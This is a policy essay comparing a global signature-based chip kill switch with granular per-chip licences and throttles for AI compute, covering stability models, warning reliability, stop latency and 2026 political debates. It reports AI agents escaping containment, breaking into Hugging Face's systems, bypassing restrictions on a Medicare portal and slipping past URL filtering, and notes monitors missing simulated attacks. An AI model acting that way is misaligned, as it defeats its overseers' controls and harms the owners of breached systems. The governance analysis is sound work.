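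With Buterin's switch, the signers could stop the chips at any time and for any reason, but they couldn't choose whose chips to stop, so it fits neither description.

*International Security Applications* suggests that new rules for the chips should take effect only if every member of a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, signs the firmware containing them. Each version would expire, so that owners couldn't keep the old rules. If the approvers disagreed about the next version, a majority could extend the current one. Without that option, a single approver could shut down every chip by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions for its signature. Buterin's three-of-three quorum gives each signer that power by design.

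The extension creates its own loophole. After all the approvers adopted stricter rules, a majority could secretly extend the old firmware for their own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

A rule that applies equally to everyone can still target one state or company. *International Security Applications* gives the example of a rule that slows a type of chip or model used mainly by one state. Similarly, if only one company trained models above a certain size, a cap just below that size would in effect target that company. Requiring every approver's consent protects the approvers, but not a company whose own government wants the rule.

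### What each side wants to avoid

Buterin favors a single switch mainly because people might misuse granular controls. Nobody could use a single switch to single out a rival or a critic, or exempt a military's locked chips from it, and the signers would learn nothing about what anyone was computing. With granular controls, somebody has to decide which chips or computations are dangerous, and usually has to collect information to do so.

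Supporters of granular controls want an option between stopping everything and doing nothing. Such controls could stop one dangerous training run while hospitals kept their AI services, and could be used early because a mistake would do little harm. The throttling paper argues that nobody can yet reliably sort AI behaviour into safe and unsafe, so the response should grow with the suspected danger. O'Gara and colleagues add that if a government could deactivate smuggled chips, it might let companies sell to countries that it would otherwise put under export controls.

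Some of these supporters share Buterin's worry about abuse. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, discuss "compliance-locked" chips, which would refuse to run work that breaks an agreement. They warn that rivals could use such enforcement against each other, and suggest requiring several parties to approve it. They also describe a licensing scheme in which inspectors would know which chips had licences but couldn't refuse one. A small, known set of the owner's own chips would approve the licences, and the inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips.

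### Four hard cases

Suppose a company begins a dangerous training run in one data centre and ignores an order to stop. Per-chip licences would work better than a global switch, which would stop every chip in the world. The issuer could refuse to renew the licences for that building, and the run would end when the current licences expired. However, the issuer would need a registry of where each chip was, and the government could often just cut off the power instead.

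The licence is more useful when nobody can find the building that holds the chips. A state might secretly move some chips and report them as lost. If the issuer then refused to license them, nobody could use them, and other states would have some reassurance even if they never learned what had happened.

A state that openly breaks an agreement is harder to deal with. *International Security Applications* models two rival blocs that value keeping their agreement at 1 and losing a race for AI dominance at 0. If *V* is the value of winning, *d* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both, and *w* is the chance that the first to break the agreement wins, breaking it doesn't pay as long as

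*V* × (1 − *d*) × *w* < 1

With *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *w* is below 0.74. If winning is worth 2, *w* has to be below 0.56. The numbers are only illustrative, but a quick response helps keep the agreement stable because it lowers *w*.

If a state breaks the agreement but its chips still obey their locks, other governments could use per-chip licences to stop those chips while keeping their own running. This would work only if the state had earlier accepted licences it couldn't issue alone, which it would have good reason to refuse. A global switch requires less trust, and a pause would stop both sides' locked chips, so the state would gain little from its head start.

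But if that state has secretly unlocked its own chips, a global pause would stop everybody else's. And if the state controls one of Buterin's three signers, it could start the pause itself. *International Security Applications* describes the same danger for an approver that refuses to sign firmware updates. It concludes that agreements based on verification alone, with no locks, would probably be more stable, because the other side could respond as soon as it detected a breach.

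In a third case, a model already in public use turns out to be dangerous, and copies are running all over the world. It would be too late to cap training. Limiting links would do little if each copy fitted on a small group of chips. FlexHEG could help if its processors had encrypted the model from the start so that only approved chips could run it, but this wouldn't stop a copy running on ordinary chips.

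Throttling would slow the copies without anyone having to find them. Delaying cache access on every chip would cut their writing speed to about a fifth of normal, while barely affecting most scientific simulations. It would slow a hospital's language model just as much, because the chip does the same kind of work for both. Even if every chip in the world had the control, about 20 percent of the writing capacity would remain, whereas Buterin's pause would leave at most 10 percent. Combining several controls could reduce capacity further, although most of the pairs simulated overlapped and achieved less together than their separate effects would suggest.

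A global switch would stop the copies on all locked chips, wherever they were. This is close to the emergency Buterin had in mind, and a global switch would deal with it better than any of the granular controls.

To silence an AI company that has criticized it, a government that issues per-chip licences could let the company's licences lapse, perhaps citing a security review. It could already send police or bring a lawsuit, but refusing a renewal is quicker and may never come before a judge. Buterin's switch couldn't be used this way because it applies to all chips at once.

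A licence system could offer some protection if, as *International Security Applications* suggests, a signature from any one of several major states were enough to keep a chip running. The chip would then stop only if all of them refused. This would protect the critic as long as one of those states was willing to sign, but it would protect the company with the dangerous training run in the same way.

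### A switch too costly to use

The main objection to a global switch is that the signers would never dare to use it, so nobody would fear it. Suppose they act only if the expected harm they would prevent is greater than the cost of acting:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Stopping chips is justified when *pH* > *C*, where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that stopping them would prevent, and *C* is the cost of stopping them. If a year's global pause would cost a tenth as much as the disaster it would prevent, the signers need to be more than 10 percent sure that the danger is real. A data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents has about a thousandth of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count. If stopping that data centre would cost a thousandth as much as the global pause and prevent the same disaster, the signers need to be only more than 0.01 percent sure.

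A developer could exploit a single switch for all chips by taking risks that were serious but not quite serious enough to justify using it. The signers would also be slow to act in an emergency, when each day of delay would matter and the evidence would probably be incomplete.

Buterin wants the switch for a fight with a runaway AI, so part of the objection doesn't apply. The switch could be valuable in that fight even if it had never deterred anyone. But the signers still have to be willing to use it, and he doesn't specify in his essay how sure they should be before they do.

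A switch can also have influence without being used. *International Security Applications* discusses a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute through operating licences. The paper doesn't predict that the veto would be used regularly. A state falling behind could threaten to use it to negotiate for a slowdown or a share of the technology. A global signature would stop the threatening country's own chips too, so the threat is most believable from a country with few locked chips and hard to believe from one with most of the world's chips.

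The signers could make the switch cheaper to use by adding intermediate speeds. Buterin doesn't propose this, but the same signatures could still work for every chip. Each signer would sign a separate message for every speed it accepted that week, and a chip would run at the fastest speed that all three had signed. If 95 percent of compute had the lock, the options might look like this:

| Fastest speed that all three sign | World compute still running |
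|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 percent |
| Half speed | 52.5 percent |
| One fifth | 24 percent |
| 1 percent | 5.95 percent |
| None | 5 percent |

The signers could order chips to run at half speed as a clear warning, on much weaker evidence than a full stop would need, and withdraw the order a week later. But if compute kept growing 2.5 times a year, new chips would make up for the slowdown in about nine months, even if they ran at half speed too. A signer who wanted a concession on trade would also be more tempted to use a half-speed order than a full stop, because it is less drastic.

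Another way to make a pause less disruptive is to sort chips into tiers. *International Security Applications* suggests that a veto might apply only to chips for AI research and development. Chips that serve the public would fall back on a permanent "baseline ruleset", which would let them run approved models but not develop new ones. A pause on research would then leave most everyday services running. However, AI models now do some of the research themselves, so a chip used only to answer prompts can still speed up AI development. The tiers would also do nothing about a dangerous model already on the approved list.

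Baker and colleagues describe a series of escalating responses to a suspected violation. An inspecting body could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a narrow area, and then demand a temporary pause of particular clusters or impose partial penalties. A global switch, even one with intermediate speeds, can't pause or slow one cluster without doing the same to all the others. It would be more believable as the last step in such a series, after milder steps had failed, than as the only step.

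The high cost of stopping all chips does discourage abuse. A government that can stop one company at little cost may do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

### Changing one control into the other

Anyone who can refuse licences to individual chips can create a global pause by refusing them all. This requires no new firmware, but if each government licenses the chips in its own territory, every government has to take part. Licensing chips individually also doesn't give owners the equal treatment that Buterin wants.

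New firmware could replace flexHEG's rules with a single check for a global signature, but the approvers could later sign another version that brought targeting back. To prevent this, the chip would need a permanent layer of code that rejected certain kinds of update. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. The designers would have to define terms like "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a processor to detect them, and they couldn't correct the permanent code afterwards. The people who control the rules might also decline to limit their own power.

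The designers could instead let owners refuse updates. *International Security Applications* calls the result a ratchet, because owners would install only the updates that gave them more freedom. Owners could then refuse any new targeted control, but they could also leave security flaws unfixed.

Changing a global switch into a granular control is easier in some ways. A firmware update could add a per-chip licence requirement to any chip with a unique identity and a root of trust, even one with a wired-in global lock. Other granular controls, such as the memory throttles, need their own circuits. O'Gara and colleagues would limit links by encrypting them. The H100 can encrypt its connection to the server's main processor, but encrypting its fast links to other chips would probably require extra hardware. Firmware could probably lower a chip's clock speed, which chips can already vary to save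 power, but that would slow every kind of work.

A manufacturer could put both controls on the same chip, with the global check wired into the circuit and the granular rules in firmware. The chip would run only if it passed both. The granular rules could then stop additional chips but couldn't exempt any from a global pause. A government therefore couldn't use them to keep its military's locked chips running during a pause, though it could still use them to shut down a critic's chips.

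## The argument for holding a pause in reserve

Somebody who prefers narrow controls might still want a global switch as a last resort, for an emergency that nothing narrower could stop. Buterin makes parts of this case in his essay but never sets it out step by step. In full, it has seven premises:

1. A recognizable warning will come before it is too late.
2. The signers will act on it.
3. Chips that stop within about a week will stop soon enough.
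4. Losing 90 to 99 percent of the world's compute would slow dangerous AI development.
5. People would use the time well.
6. Keeping the switch ready costs little until someone uses it.
7. Nothing simpler does the same job.

A pause succeeds only if premises 1 to 5 all hold. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An emergency measure can still be worth having at those odds if it is cheap and there is no better alternative.

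### Recognizing the emergency

Events in 2026 suggest that some kind of warning is likely. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

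The general pace of progress is visible too. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. But the growth is smooth, so it gives no obvious point at which to stop the world's chips.

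The signers would also need evidence that companies keep secret, and Buterin's scheme gives them no right to inspect anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, even by people who saw all of it.

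Companies can also be slow to tell outsiders. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. Companies may also miss incidents themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed the same 20 attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time.

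False alarms are a further problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a real one in a given year, the warning system detects 80 percent of real ones, and it raises a false alarm in one quiet year out of ten. When the alarm sounds, the chance that it is real is

(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 7.5 percent

After a single warning, the chance of disaster is still below the 10 percent needed to justify a pause that does a tenth as much harm as the disaster it prevents, so the signers should not act on that warning alone. A second, independent warning that is equally reliable would raise the chance to about 39 percent. The signers would therefore need several sources of information, preferably including some that don't depend on the companies.

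### Deciding to stop

If all three bodies must sign, any one of them can start a pause by not signing. That is easier than getting governments to agree to order one. AI companies might welcome a pause. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who think they can't safely slow down alone and want outsiders to restrain the whole field.

Developers have shown that they will stop their own work, at least briefly. After one of its research models got around its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. Stopping nearly everyone's chips for a year would be a much harder decision. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, doubts that people would use even a simple switch, because shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs. "The incentives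 are just not aligned," he says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*

Signers could publish a rule in advance for when to pause, which might help, but they would face the same arguments as OpenAI about whether the evidence met it. OpenAI's safety policy says that if a model reaches a critical level of risk, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed that line. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI interpreted it itself.

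International rivalry would make leaders more hesitant to pause. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) notes that any move to slow American companies could give China an advantage. A global signature requirement only partly removes this worry while Huawei's chips have no lock.

Practice might make refusing to sign less daunting. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for about five minutes every six months, with penalties for anyone who doesn't comply. If the signatures carried exact dates and didn't overlap, signers could run this drill by leaving a five-minute gap between one week's permission and the next. The drill would also reveal which services kept running on unlocked chips, but not whether the signers would accept the losses of a real pause.

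### A week against a few hours

The September incident at OpenAI lasted hours, much less than the term of a weekly licence. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

OpenAI has since made its controls faster. In a document published on 18 November, it said that it trains its models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

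| Method | Time from the decision to the stop |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's central halt | Up to 35 seconds |
| A signal that each chip must receive every minute | About a minute |
| OpenAI's manual stop in September | 2.5 hours after a human acknowledged the alert |
| Daily signatures that last three days | 2 to 3 days |
| Weekly signatures that last seven days | Up to 7 days |

If an emergency comes at a random moment in the week and the signers immediately decide to withhold their signatures, Buterin's chips take three and a half days to stop on average, with a one in seven chance of stopping within a day. OpenAI's improved monitoring would have given a little over a day's warning of the Hugging Face breach, so a weekly licence would probably have stopped the agents too late.

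Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, whom Hall interviewed, suggested the signal in the table's second row. It would be fast enough for most incidents, but a two-minute network fault would stop an honest owner's chips.

A week matters much less if the danger is that AI development as a whole is getting out of control. At the growth rate METR reports, the length of the tasks that models can complete rises by about 4.5 percent a week, so a pause that started a week late would allow only a little more progress.

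Buterin's fast-moving fight lies somewhere in between. If a dangerous AI was running in one data centre, its operator could stop it long before the signatures expired. If it had spread to thousands of machines with different owners, local stops might fail, but a global stop several days later could still take away most of its compute. Vermeer considers local cut-offs technically trivial but calls a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do". A lock already built into the chips would make a worldwide cut-off easier.

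### How much a cut would slow

AI developers need compute to train models, test new ideas and run the AI systems that do a growing share of their research. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, summarized in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. A deep cut in compute would therefore remove much of this AI labour as well as the capacity to train models and run experiments.

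It is less clear whether progress would continue with limited compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) asks whether AI could keep speeding up its own improvement with a fixed amount of compute. He thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would hold research back. But he still finds it plausible that a shortage would slow research later, especially if researchers can discover some improvements only by training at larger scales. Buterin would cut compute by at least 90% rather than hold it fixed, which would make such bottlenecks more likely.

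More efficient algorithms would gradually undo the cut. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that they would soon make any fixed limit on compute out of date. If a pause leaves a fraction *r* of compute running, and algorithms do *e* times as much with the same compute each year, the remaining chips can match the original total after

*t* = log(1 ÷ *r*) ÷ log *e*

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time to offset a 90 percent cut | Time to offset a 99 percent cut |
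|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 1 year | 2 years |

Researchers would also find improvements more slowly without their usual chips, so these times are probably too short. With a twofold or threefold gain each year, even the smaller cut would have some effect throughout a two-year pause.

A pause could reduce dangerous research by less than it reduces total compute, because owners could move their remaining chips to that research. Suppose a company normally uses a fifth of its compute for research and the rest to serve customers. If a pause left it with a tenth of its original compute and it put all of that into research, its research compute would fall only by half. Governments would need rules on how unlocked chips are used, and they would have to enforce those rules by means other than the lock.

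### Using the time, and starting again

OpenAI's pauses are small tests of whether developers use a pause well. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and tightened security. In September, another model found a gap in the filtering of internet addresses and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then planned to validate its fixes, do more adversarial testing, and retrain that model from scratch with better safeguards. The company found useful work to do, but the September incident showed that two weeks had not been enough.

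During those pauses, OpenAI still had its chips. In a global pause, safety researchers would lose the chips they need to run and test models. The signers couldn't exempt safety research without breaking the rule of equal treatment. Governments could rent unlocked chips for that research, but they would be competing with everyone else who wanted them. Some preparations, such as repairing vulnerable software, stockpiling vaccines or negotiating a treaty, need much less AI compute.

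Restarting the chips after a pause could undo part of the delay. Suppose a pause cuts usable compute by 90 percent, but factories keep building chips and the total stock grows 2.5-fold each year. If the signatures resumed after two years, usable compute would jump within days from 0.1 to 6.25 times its original level, an increase of about 62-fold. Buyers would probably order far fewer chips while they couldn't switch them on, but even with no new production, usable compute would increase tenfold. Developers would also have two years of untested ideas to try at once.

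The lasting delay depends on when the pause begins. Let *D* be its length in years and *L* the number of years of normal progress that remain before AI reaches some dangerous ability. Assume that progress stops completely during the pause, then runs *k* times as fast as normal until it catches up with where it would have been. The dangerous ability arrives later by

delay = *D* − *L* × (1 − 1 ÷ *k*)

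or not at all later if that is negative. With a one-year pause and progress at double speed afterwards, a pause that starts three months before the danger delays it by ten and a half months. One that starts a year before delays it by six months, and one that starts two years before gains nothing. This supports Buterin's idea of saving the pause for a critical period. Unfortunately, it also gives the signers a reason to wait until the last moment, when a late warning or a slow decision would do the most damage.

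If the chips had intermediate settings, the three signers could restart them gradually, allowing one-fifth speed first and half speed a few months later. Testers could examine new models at each stage. Companies would press for full speed, but all three signers would have to agree before anyone got it.

### The cost of waiting

Before an emergency, the switch has ordinary costs, such as building the locks, running the signing bodies and suffering an occasional accidental stop. Suppose these come to $50 billion a year. If an emergency has a 1 percent chance each year and the switch works a third of the time, it is worth having when

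0.01 × 0.33 × harm prevented > $50 billion

For the switch to be worthwhile, the harm would have to be more than about $15 trillion, roughly an eighth of what the world economy produces in a year. The emergency Buterin describes would be far worse than that, so ordinary costs are a weak objection. A 1 percent yearly chance of a mistaken pause that cost $5 trillion would double the expected cost, but the switch would still be worthwhile for a large enough catastrophe.

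A more serious drawback is that developers might take bigger risks if they thought somebody else could always stop the chips. Suppose this raised the yearly chance of an emergency from 1 to 1.5 percent. A switch that worked a third of the time would leave a 1 percent chance of an unstopped emergency, the same as with no switch. Governments would therefore have to keep requiring the safety measures they would want without the switch.

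### Simpler ways to stop the chips

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70 percent of the world's AI compute, so the American government could stop most of the world's AI chips without any new hardware if those companies obeyed an order to shut them down. They could also carry out such an order much faster than a weekly licence could expire.

Orders to companies wouldn't reach all of the world's AI chips, though. Even if every owner that Epoch AI could name obeyed, 22 percent of the compute in its count would keep running. Governments could presumably trace much of that 22 percent, but they would also have to agree to issue the orders, and each could exempt its own military.

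Cutting the power is just as simple where officials know the location and can get in, though they would also have to stop the backup generators. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how large a data centre has to be for outsiders to find it. One with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A program for recognizing data centres in satellite pictures found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

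Owners who deliberately hide their chips could conceal more. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger ones would be hard to conceal. A tenth of the 20.2 million would fill about 200 sites of 10,000, so a few such sites wouldn't prevent a 90 percent cut, but they might be enough for a dangerous project. Withholding the weekly signature would stop any locked chips at those sites, but not the older, unlocked chips.

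Inspectors could watch the larger data centres instead. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes connecting simple recording devices to existing network cables. The devices would give the inspecting country only hashes of the traffic. That country could later choose random samples for the owner to put through a secure check, which would show whether the work had broken the agreed rules without revealing the data. The goal is to install the system within weeks or months, for less than 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally below 1 percent.

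The draft assumes that rival states will never fully trust each other's chips, even after inspection, so it has each side rely on simple devices of its own. This gives it a big political advantage over a lock, because a lock made by an American company would depend on China having the kind of trust that the draft rules out. But the devices would only provide evidence of a violation. A government would still have to send somebody to cut the power, and might first have to establish whether a mismatch came from cheating or a fault.

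The lock's clearest advantage over all these methods is that it would make a pause easier to sustain after the first day. Governments would have to keep enforcing a shutdown order for a year or two while owners lobbied against it and rivals looked for exemptions. Locked chips would stay off unless all three signers agreed to restart them. For an emergency that lasted hours or days, orders and power cuts would be quicker and much easier to arrange.

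### Kill switches in the politics of 2026

Politicians and AI companies discussed kill switches throughout the second half of 2026, but they usually didn't mean Buterin's lock. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a statement in July, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to help build tools to "deliberately pace" AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put the number above 1,200 and described the goal as an international framework that could throttle development. A chip lock could be one of those tools, but the signers did not necessarily support one.

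Lieu's own AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in September. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model or tool, according to the German broadcaster DW. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), opposed the bill for the reason given in its headline.

In Britain, the debate was about shutting down data centres. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a proposal by the Labour MP Alex Sobel to let a minister order this as a last resort. Members of the House of Lords also called for emergency powers, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected the idea in September. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call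 for ‘kill switch’*.

Hale (2026) covered the decision under the headline *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'*. This is the main objection to a national switch, that American systems would keep running. A global signature would answer that objection, but Britain couldn't create one without the countries that make the chips.

Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took no side on chip locks in *AI Kill Switches*. They explain that people can interrupt an AI system at many levels, including single chips, whole data centres, software and network connections. They want officials to look for the least disruptive method that would end the incident, and to know in advance who controls it. They accept that an escaped agent might require several broad measures at once. Buterin's scheme would make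 it very clear whom to call, but would nearly always be the most disruptive choice.

In its September article on kill switches, Axios calls the CNAS operating licence "the proposed ultimate kill switch" but does not recommend it.

CNAS supports licences in chips, as do Al Ramiah and colleagues, who say the licences would work only alongside chip tracking and legal controls. Dataconomy reports that Richard Ho of OpenAI has proposed real-time kill switches in AI hardware clusters, though a switch in a cluster could leave the cluster's operator in charge. Nitzberg's signal is closer to Buterin's idea, since "the authorities" would have to send it to every data-centre chip. Nitzberg doesn't say whether all the chips would receive the same signal or the authorities could leave some out.
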